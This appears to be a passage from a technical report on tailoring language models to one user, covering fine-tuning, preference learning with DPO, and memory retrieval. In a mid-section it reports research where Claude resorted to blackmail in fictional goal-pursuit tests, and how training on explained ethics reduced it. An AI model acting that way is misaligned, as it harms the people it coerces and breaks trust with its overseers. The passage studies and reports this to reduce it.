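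LoRA adapters did not solve the problem, as accuracy on the third set still ended between 78% and 84%. Self-distillation worked much better. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This method saves a copy of the model after the first pass and penalises later training for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer when it lacks the facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke each training answer into separate claims and tested whether the original model could recall them. They then trained versions of the model on the same requests, varying the share of claims in the answers that it already knew, and asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

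| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported share of claims | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the model refuse far more often. It gave fewer correct facts in total, but a larger share of what it wrote was correct.

Fine-tuning a model on a letter in which Mara mentions her aunt's boat in Porto trains it to produce a detail it has no way of knowing. Across hundreds of letters, this could teach it to invent similar details whenever someone asks about her family. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes earlier work in which models, given questions they could not answer, imitated the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Details invented by a model trained on Mara's letters would therefore sound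 like her, which would make them harder to spot.

Putting the facts in the input can reduce this risk. Becker and colleagues count only the claims a model must supply from memory, so if a note about the aunt came before the letter, the model would not need to invent her. In the novelists' training pairs, each input already described the events of the excerpt, which left mainly the style for the model to learn.

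If a model has to store facts in its weights, documents may be a better training format than questions and answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) turned documents about Anthropic's model Claude into questions and answers, and trained separate models on each format. The models trained on documents recalled facts better and fabricated less, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models have already learned to absorb facts from documents, while question-and-answer training may teach a model that its character makes things up on the subject.

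### Rules that spread too far or not far enough

A model has to apply a rule for treating Mara in situations the examples do not cover, without applying it to other people. Training on "Cut it" could teach a model to be blunt about Mara's drafts, blunt about everyone's drafts, or generally unkind, since all three fit the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Blunt editing is not bad behaviour, so their result does not predict the same outcome for Mara, but it is a reason to test her adapter on more than drafts.

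Narrow training can also fail to generalise when its designers want it to. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests where it could reach an assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Expanding that dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

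A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well, even though it looked much less like the test. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader behavioural audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its constitution.

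In its public constitution, Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, even though neither the documents nor the stories were written to resemble the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests they had associated some of what they learned with the name "Claude" without fully adopting it as their own.

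These experiments concern a company's account of how its own model should behave, not a private person's wishes, but they suggest that Mara could try including reasons in her examples. An editor's comment could say "Cut the second sentence, because it repeats the first and you want to hear that now rather than from a reviewer." The reason might help a model work out what to say about a weak title or a dull opening, and recognize that she didn't ask it to be as blunt with her friends. Anthropic used Claude to generate millions of tokens of explanation from a long document that already gave reasons. Mara's web page gives none, so a program expanding it would have to guess why she wants bluntness, and she would need to check that the guesses were right.

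## Fine-tuning on a person's comparisons between answers

Mara can usually tell which of two reviews she prefers, even if she can't explain what makes criticism useful to her. She can choose in seconds without writing either review, and a developer can use her choice for preference fine-tuning.

### From choices to a training loss

Most preference fine-tuning relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for choices published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring answer more often the larger the difference:

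*P*(A preferred to B | *x*) = e^*r*(*x*, A) / (e^*r*(*x*, A) + e^*r*(*x*, B)) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))

Here *x* is the request, *r*(*x*, A) is the reward of answer A to that request, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70% and 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a comparison can't show whether Mara liked both answers or neither.

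The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices. It then trains the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form:

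π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

In this formula, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model, called the reference, writes the whole answer *y*. The ideal model's probability for the same answer is π\*(*y* | *x*). The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). Both answers to a request share the same *Z*(*x*), so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

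*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_w | *x*)/π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l | *x*)/π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)])

The chosen answer is *y*_w (the winner), the rejected one is *y*_l (the loser), and π is the model in training. The logarithms are natural, and the training program averages the loss over all comparisons. At the start π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, both answers can become less likely as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

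### How pooling outvotes Mara

Suppose a user writes "I've finished my novel." Answer A opens with "Congratulations!" and answer B asks which chapter worries the user most. A developer shows both to many raters and pools their choices without names. Seventy per cent prefer A, but Mara prefers B.

The average loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of choosing A equals A's share of the vote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove this for reward models and for DPO in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. If A has 70% of the vote, the reward difference between A and B must be ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.847, to minimize the loss. In DPO, this difference is β times the change in the log-ratio of A's probability to B's. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log-ratio has to rise by about 8.47, which makes A about 4,800 times likelier relative to B than before. If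 the original model was equally likely to write either, the trained model would write B about once for every 4,800 times it wrote A.

The table gives the same calculation for other votes and for β = 0.5.

| Share of raters preferring A | Increase in A's odds against B, β = 0.5 | Increase in A's odds against B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.08 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 2.25 times | 58 times |
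| 70% | 5.4 times | 4,800 times |
| 90% | 81 times | 3.5 billion times |

With β = 1, a 70% vote would multiply the odds by only 7/3, the same ratio as the vote. A low β turns a moderate majority into near-certainty. These are the optima for a single pair, in a model free to assign any probabilities. Real training stops well before reaching them, and the same weights also have to fit thousands of other pairs.

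Pooling raters' preferences gives a less accurate estimate for the minority. If each rater always makes the same choice, the pooled estimate of a 70% preference for A is off by 30 percentage points for a rater who prefers A and by 70 points for Mara, who prefers the other answer. Li and colleagues show that the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

A model trained on pooled data can still reflect Mara's preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that different people ask different things, so a model trained on everyone's choices can learn preferences that go with a type of request. If most people who ask about essay structure like blunt answers, Mara will get blunt answers to those questions even if the model has no information about her. The model serves her less well when people who want a different kind of answer make the same requests.

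The 70% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. It could also mean that 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference but split evenly because the form makes them pick one, in which case nobody prefers B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data comes from lasting differences between raters, from answers that were never really either-or, or from both. One remedy is to collect more than a binary choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work arguing for three-way feedback because two-way choices can't always separate groups with different tastes.

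### Pooled comparisons as an election

With more than two possible answers, pooling raters' comparisons works like a voting system. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's training data. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but the rater's mood and instructions also count.

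They prove that training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. The Borda count of answer *a* is

BC(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ_*b* *p*(*a*, *b*)

where *N* is the number of possible answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers *a* to *b*. An answer ranks highly if it wins many comparisons across the whole range of alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

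A Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. If four students in five come from richer families, most will prefer answers that leave it out. Suppose reading about the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of those four and gives the fifth 100 points. Mentioning it would raise the average benefit by about 19 points, but the model learns to leave it out. The votes would have been identical if the fifth student had gained only 1 point, so no method can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The Borda ranking matches average benefit in some conditions, such as when disagreement amounts to similar random noise around every answer.

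*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and shows that DPO can favour an answer few people strongly prefer. In its example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, winning only about 50.3% of their comparisons against either alternative.

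The outcome also depends on which answers the developer offered. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited comparisons. Mara's favourite could lose to another answer because of how often a program generated a third answer that she didn't want.

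Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as in elections that use the Borda count. If Mara's favourite answer has one strong rival, she could help her favourite by voting for weak answers over the rival, even when she prefers the rival.

Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person, not the person's name. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal that raters disagree about it. The model doesn't learn from either method what Mara in particular would choose.

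### Personalised DPO

Tailoring a model to Mara requires training data that identifies which choices are hers. Li and colleagues proposed personalised DPO for this purpose, and Kirk and colleagues used it for PRISM-X. The PRISM-X training data came from PRISM, an earlier project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave 68,371 ratings to answers from 21 language models, or about 46 ratings per person. Participants rated answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", but the training pairs record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, not how far apart their ratings were.

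Kirk and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Before each request, their system inserts ten vectors that represent the user. They take the place of the vectors for ten ordinary tokens but correspond to no words, so nobody can read them as a description of the person. For user *i*, the system computes them as

*e*_i = *V* · *w*_i

where *V* is a bank of ten shared components, each the size of the full set of ten vectors, and *w*_i is a list of ten numbers that says how much of each component to use. If one component happened to go with curt answers and another with warm ones, training might give Mara a large weight on the first and a small or negative weight on the second. In practice the components have no such labels.

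Sharing the components makes it possible to learn from so few ratings. Ten free vectors for this model would contain about 41,000 numbers, far too many to estimate from 46 ratings. With shared components, training has to fit only ten numbers for Mara alone, while everyone's choices help to shape the components. However, the system can represent her only as a mixture of patterns found across the whole group. If nobody else shares her taste, the ten components may not capture it.

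Training uses each comparison twice, once with the person's own vectors and once with a generic set:

*L* = −α log σ(Δ_u) − (1 − α) log σ(Δ_0)

Δ_u and Δ_0 are both the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, but the model in training receives user *u*'s vectors for Δ_u and the generic vectors for Δ_0. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5.

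In the novel example, the user-specific term pushes the model towards B when Mara's vectors are present. When they are absent, the generic term, which pools all the votes, pushes it towards A. An unknown user gets the generic vectors, and therefore roughly the answers ordinary DPO would have produced. The same happens to Mara if she opens a new account, because the system finds her vectors by her user identifier. Training also updates an adapter that all users share, so her choices slightly affect other people's answers, and theirs affect hers.

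Li and colleagues first tested the method on ten simulated raters of summaries of Reddit posts. Seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter one. Ordinary DPO made the model's summaries longer, as the majority preferred. With personalised DPO, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Empty summaries were correct in this simulation because, under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who always chooses the shorter text has an infinitely strong preference for it, and no text is shorter than an empty one. A real reader who always chose the shorter of two summaries would presumably still want a summary.

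They also trained three versions on PRISM data and compared them with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o, acting as each user, rated the personalised answer at least as good in 62–66% of 76 cases. When Kirk and colleagues asked 530 of the real participants, the personalised model did only slightly better than one trained on pooled choices.

### Other ways to learn one person's rewards

A developer can build a reward model that scores answers differently for each user, instead of changing the model that writes the answers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three common designs. One compresses a user's choices into a vector, one adjusts some of the reward model's weights for each user, and one places the user's past comparisons in the reward model's input.

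The last design is the simplest, but such a model may make little use of which answer won. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past comparisons, which should make them describe a user with the opposite taste. On average, about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, since adding them raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one test, but they may have relied on other clues, such as the subjects the user had asked about. Wang and colleagues' alternative converts each comparison into a small temporary change to the model's weights, and improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

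Other work tries to use fewer comparisons from each person. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test with simulated users, each a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Researchers can use it to study how to learn a user's preferences with the help of data from users with similar tastes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to people who are not in its training data, and tests it on PRISM and on comparisons of Reddit summaries.

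### When comparisons change a model's values

A model can learn from comparisons only the differences that exist between the answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much this limits the effect of preference fine-tuning on a model's values. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the researchers treated the average probabilities of these stances as the model's values on a topic.

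The experiments used four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, and applied supervised fine-tuning to each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains about 47,000 instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

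These shifts matched the datasets. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach political views. WildChat's neutral answers were neutral largely because the model that wrote them refused to take a side.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference fine-tuning with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 comparisons. They tried DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that does without a reference model). The models mostly kept the values set by supervised fine-tuning. On abortion, immigration and climate action, DPO with UltraFeedback moved no stance by more than 13 points. Some other shifts were larger. For example, SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points.

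The researchers' explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. To test it, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answer marked as better and others with the labels reversed. The table shows how much DPO changed the smaller Llama model, in percentage points, after supervised fine-tuning on WildChat.

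| Topic | Change in support when supporting answers won | Change in opposition when opposing answers won |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +90 |
| Immigration | +53 | +46 |
| Climate action | +44 | +57 |
| Death penalty | +30 | +81 |
| Racism | −7 | +15 |

When the compared answers differed widely, comparisons could override what supervised fine-tuning had taught, though not on every topic. The method also seemed to matter, since PPO changed none of these figures by more than 14 points. But some of DPO's greater effect may come from its learning rate, which was 20 times that of PPO or SimPO because Bhatia and colleagues used the usual settings for each method.

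The experiments concern political stances in fairly small models, while Mara's wish for blunt criticism is partly a matter of tone, which common preference datasets do vary. But she would still face the same limit. If both reviews in every pair begin by praising her draft, her choices can't show that she would prefer no praise, however many she makes.

### What a choice leaves out

Suppose Mara prefers "Which chapter worries you most?" to "Congratulations! Finishing a novel is a huge achievement, and you should be proud." The answer she chose is shorter, asks a question, has no exclamation mark, focuses on the book and does not congratulate her. Any of these differences could be why she chose it. If she also chose the shorter answer in most of her other pairs, the model may learn to be brief and give her two-line reviews when she wanted two blunt pages. PRISM tried to reduce this problem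 by telling the models to keep their answers under 50 words.

Better pairs can narrow the possibilities. If two answers were the same length and asked the same question, but only one congratulated her, comparing them would isolate the effect of the congratulations. But someone has to suspect that congratulations matter before writing that pair. Her choice also would not show whether she finds them insincere, embarrassing or merely a waste of time, and the reason affects what she would want elsewhere. She might welcome specific praise for a good paragraph if she finds congratulations insincere, but might not if they embarrass her.

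Mara could give the reason for her choice in one sentence, but the DPO loss takes only a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The personalised version adds just the user's vectors. PRISM participants did write comments about the answers and descriptions of how they wanted an AI to behave. But in PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained the personalised model on choices and user identifiers alone. They put the written comments and descriptions into profiles, which some of the prompted models received as text in the input.

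## Retrieval of personal records when a question is asked

A stored note can include information that a comparison leaves out. If congratulations embarrass Mara, she can say so in one sentence, and software can, without training the model, add that sentence to its input whenever she finishes a chapter. But the sentence affects an answer only if a program records it, keeps it in a usable form and finds it at the right moment, and the model then uses it.

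### From a remark to a stored note

Suppose Mara asks an assistant to polish an email to a dinner host, and the email mentions that she eats fish but not meat. A typical memory system uses a program, often another call to a language model, to pick out details worth keeping. It may skip her diet because the conversation is about the email's wording.

A product may also leave out some subjects by policy. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store information about topics such as health or religious beliefs by default. If Mara's email explains that she gave up meat on her doctor's advice, Claude might not save that detail unless she changes a setting.

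The program then shortens the remark to "eats fish, not meat," which keeps both facts. "Vegetarian" would omit that the person eats fish, and "likes seafood" would omit that they don't eat meat.

When the system stores the note, it must also determine whether the note replaces an older one. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a common method in which each fact gets a key that names a person and a property, such as "Mara: diet". When a new value arrives under the same key, the system retires the old one. If the system mistakenly files a message about Mara's favourite restaurant under "Mara: diet", the note about fish disappears from later searches.

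### How software searches for notes

When Mara asks "What should I cook on Saturday?", the software scores every note for relevance to the question and adds the best few to the model's input. In Deng and Sinchaisri's main tests, the limit was six facts and 800 characters, so a relevant note ranked seventh would have had no effect.

BM25, a widely used scoring method, scores a note by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The note "Eats fish, not meat" shares no words with Mara's question, so it scores zero and ranks below "Has a train to catch on Saturday".

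Embedding search compares subjects instead of words. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the note's vector **c**:

sim(**q**, **c**) = (**q** · **c**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**c**‖)

Similarity search can connect a question about cooking with a note about fish, but it can miss notes that matter to a question about a different subject. If a user named Mara asks for help planning a weekend in Buenos Aires, notes about her earlier trips will probably score higher than the note about her diet, even though she will need to eat there. Similarly, the note "Dislikes congratulations" has little in common with the message "Here is my last chapter", although it should affect the reply.

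In an example from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a recommendation, and embedding search returns the user's general reflections on creativity but misses a recent message about a new interest in recording nature. Old and new preferences on the same subject also have similar vectors, so a high similarity score does not show which preference is current.

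Singh and colleagues found better passages for knowledge-heavy tasks when they searched with text close to the answer instead of with the question, though results on other tasks barely changed. A search for "mackerel recipe" would find Mara's note easily, but the software would already need to know her diet to write that query.

A system can also skip the search and put a short profile into every conversation. Claude's older memory feature, which Anthropic describes as a legacy version for Enterprise plans, does this with a summary that it updates every 24 hours. If the summary includes Mara's diet, the model receives it without a search. However, every line of the summary also takes up space in conversations where it is irrelevant.

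### How the losses multiply

Suppose a system writes a usable note about Mara's diet 90% of the time. When it has the note, it finds it for 80% of the questions where it matters, and when the model receives the note, it acts on it 70% of the time. The chance that her remark improves a later dinner suggestion is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about half. These rates are invented. Each one counts only the cases that survived the earlier steps, which is why they can be multiplied. A perfect search would raise the total only to 63%. If deciding, summarising, storing, scoring, inserting and answering each worked 90% of the time, the total would be 53%.

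### Preferences that models recall but do not use

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested how often a system that can state a preference also acts on it. The study used 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people, each with a conversation history of about 30,000 tokens. It tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. The Know test asked about the preference directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test made a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference.

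GPT-5 scored the Act test by comparing the system's answer with one from the same model without memory. The system passed only if the answer with memory took better account of the preference.

The researchers also wrote each preference into the history as an explicit statement, as a side detail in another task, and as behaviour from which a reader could infer it. Four models received the whole history. Twelve memory systems supplied selected information to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows the share of tests that some of these systems passed.

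| System | Explicit: Know | Explicit: Act | Side detail: Know | Side detail: Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 71.9% | 56.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.7% | 37.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, embedding search | 97.6% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, BM25 | 86.7% | 19.3% | 16.8% | 12.0% |

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it recalled, averaged over the three ways of expressing a preference. GPT-4o-mini with the whole history acted on only 16.3%, although the history easily fitted into its input. Its share rose to 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. A short list of facts can therefore be more useful to a weak model than the complete record.

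Details mentioned in passing were harder to recall than preferences the system had to infer. The conversations behind the inferred preferences stayed on the subject, whereas a detail such as Mara's diet would be one clause in an email. Of the preferences they recalled, systems acted least often on those about health, perhaps because choosing a picnic site to suit a pollen allergy takes more reasoning than choosing a restaurant to suit a favourite cuisine.

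Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which the Mem0 system passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation. If it then passed, they attributed the original failure to the search. If it still failed, they gave it a plain statement of the preference. If it passed with that statement, they concluded that it had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. If it failed again, they concluded that it could not apply the preference even when it was stated plainly.

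| How the history expressed the preference | Search failed | Model did not extract it | Model did not apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Side detail | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

In nearly half of the failures with explicit preferences, the search found enough to answer a direct question about the preference but missed it when a request only implied it. Similarity search has the same weakness in Mara's Buenos Aires example. A better search would not have fixed most of the other failures.

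The scoring may sometimes exaggerate the gap, because a model with memory has little room to do better if the version without memory already suggests a suitable picnic. But each preference appeared in a single passage with few competing passages, and the researchers expect a larger gap in real histories.

### Errors in the inserted text

A model can also receive the wrong information. Deng and Sinchaisri checked the inserted text before any model wrote an answer. They generated messages about details such as appointments and projects, most of which changed over time, and ran 1,200 requests. In one example, a meeting with Alex Chen moves from 9:30 to 10:45, and the user later begins to type "the standup with Alex is at".

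When the system ignored keys, 70.3% of inputs contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one. With correct keys, no inputs did, and the choice of search method mattered much less. BM25 did as well as a more elaborate method once it also had the names of the people in the conversation, and embedding search did slightly worse.

Assigning the keys is harder. Four language models missed between 5 and 25 of the messages that needed a key, while a simple rule-based program missed 245. But the models filed 13 to 93 messages under the wrong property, which the rule-based program never did. When a revision is missed, both values stay in view and the model may still pick the right one, but a misfiled message can silently remove a correct fact about something else. As a result, 56–64% of inputs were free of errors with the language models' keys, compared with 78% with the rule-based program's.

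Those tests used a short, fixed list of properties, which a real person's conversations don't come with. On 32 questions from LongMemEval, a public benchmark of long chat histories, each method gave the old and new versions of a fact the same key at most twice.

Retrieval can also bring in facts about the wrong person when a first name is ambiguous. If Mara has two friends called Alex and asks what to cook for one of them, the input might contain the other's allergies. Of 223 requests with an ambiguous first name, 145 retrieved a fact about the wrong person. Considering who the user was talking to, and who they had discussed together, cut such errors from 12.1% to 3.2% of all requests. When the store held no answer, every method without a special check still returned somebody else's details.

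Inserting more notes to be safe also slows the model's response. Finding the notes took little time, about a tenth of a millisecond with BM25 and about 18 milliseconds with embedding search. But on the researchers' hardware, the added text raised the median wait for the model's first token from 0.33 to 1.22 seconds.

Bad inputs led to worse answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the current value in 92.9% of 240 completions when the system used keys, and in 70.4% when it did not. Scoring only the final answer would not reveal the cases in which the model received two values and happened to give the right one.

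### Training the search and the answer together

Qin and colleagues replace similarity with a measure of usefulness. For a past message *c*, a question *q* and the correct answer *a*, the score is

*S*(*c*) = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*)

This score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose a model gives a mackerel recipe a probability of 0.02 from Mara's question alone and 0.2 when it also has her diet note. The note scores ln 10, or about 2.3. A note about her Saturday train leaves the probability at 0.02 and scores zero, even though it shares a word with the question.

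The usefulness score requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. When somebody asks a new question, the system first ranks past messages by how much each one raises the log probability of the question, log *p*(*q* | *c*) − log *p*(*q*), and keeps the top 10 or 20. A model fine-tuned on the usefulness scores then selects zero to five of these. The same model, trained on both tasks, answers the question. The first step can still drop a note like Mara's if her diet does little to make a question about Buenos Aires more likely.

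The researchers tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice questions about past conversations. The table gives average accuracy for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights.

| How the system chose past messages | Did the model train on the tasks? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | No | 62.4% |
| Whole history | No | 64.1% |
| Usefulness score, using the correct answer | No | 66.1% |
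| Selector trained on similarity labels | Yes | 82.6% |
| Selector trained on usefulness labels | Yes | 84.9% |

The best existing memory system reached 65.6%, but much of the 19-point difference came from training. Without training, even selecting records based on the correct answer was less than 4 points better than selecting them by similarity. With training, similarity labels did nearly as well as usefulness labels. The usefulness score helped most on the benchmark that required the most inference about preferences, where it raised accuracy from 68.6% to 77.3%.

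Qin and colleagues present joint training as a strength because the model learns to work with the short selections it will receive. But the trained model also learns the benchmarks' question format, which the untrained models did not learn. The test sets were small (74 to 374 questions each), and the researchers had removed some questions for which they found no useful evidence using their own scores. So it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to an open-ended request for a dinner plan.

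### What pretraining has already supplied

Retrieval helps less if the model already has the information. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula for how much retrieval lowers their models' loss on the correct answer:

gain = *C* · (*N*/10⁹)^−δ · (*D*/10*N*)^−ζ · log(1 + η*R*/10⁹)

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of pretraining tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the searchable collection. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, δ was 0.814 and ζ was 0.388. According to the formula, using ten times as many weights with the same amount of training text per weight divides the gain from retrieval by about 6.5. Using ten times as much training text per weight divides it by about 2.4.

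On seven of nine benchmarks, the fits showed smaller and less heavily trained models gaining more. But larger and more heavily trained models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Both results can hold because a passage can greatly raise a small model's probability for the right answer while still leaving a wrong answer more likely.

When a model had little pretraining, retrieved passages from outside its training data helped more than passages from within it. This advantage generally shrank towards zero as pretraining increased. One likely reason is that web pages repeat each other, so a heavily trained model's training data already contains most of the information on a new page.

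More web text will not supply Mara's diet, because that fact appears only in her emails. Singh and colleagues did not test private facts, but Feng and colleagues ran a similar check. Without the conversation history, each of their four models answered fewer than 3% of the Know questions correctly. With an explicit statement somewhere in the input, GPT-4o answered 99% correctly.

Retrieval is most clearly useful for private facts, because they are too rare for a model to learn in pretraining, and fine-tuning on many of them can make the model invent others. Retrieving a record of a famous writer's best-known opinions may add little to what a large model has already learned.

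### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe how the main assistants handle personal records in late 2026.

| Assistant | What it saves | What it summarises | What it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Details the user asks it to remember, and others it finds useful | Past chats and other context, in a summary it keeps updating | Past chats, files and connected apps, when they seem likely to help |
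| Claude | Separate topics, written during chats | Each project, in its own summary | Past chats, on paid plans |
| Gemini | Information the user enters or asks it to remember | What it has learned about the user, grouped by category | Past chats and connected Google apps, when they seem likely to help |

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, was a list of saved details. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes its replacement, a background process that combines information from many conversations and revises entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response. It can use remembered details in web searches, so a user's diet might affect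 which restaurants it finds.

Claude now saves topics during a conversation, so a change can affect the next chat without waiting for a daily summary. Its searches of past chats appear as steps in the conversation. Each project has a separate memory, and searches inside a project cover only that project. If Mara mentions her diet in a project about her novel, Claude may not have that information when she asks for a recipe outside that project.

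Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and search history if the user connects them. Google says that for each prompt, Gemini checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. In November 2026 Google added a page where users can review what Gemini remembers. WAM's news agency report *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) lists the page's categories, including relationships, work, travel and lifestyle.

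In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Recall was higher than adherence in both years, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. But OpenAI used separate tests for the two, so the difference between them is not the share of remembered preferences that ChatGPT fails to use.

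## The same statement placed in the prompt and in the weights

A model can learn that Mara eats no meat from a line in its prompt or from fine-tuning. Researchers give a model the same statement each way and compare how it behaves. Most of these experiments use false statements, because a model that acts on one probably got it from the prompt or the fine-tuning rather than from earlier training.

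### Belief depth

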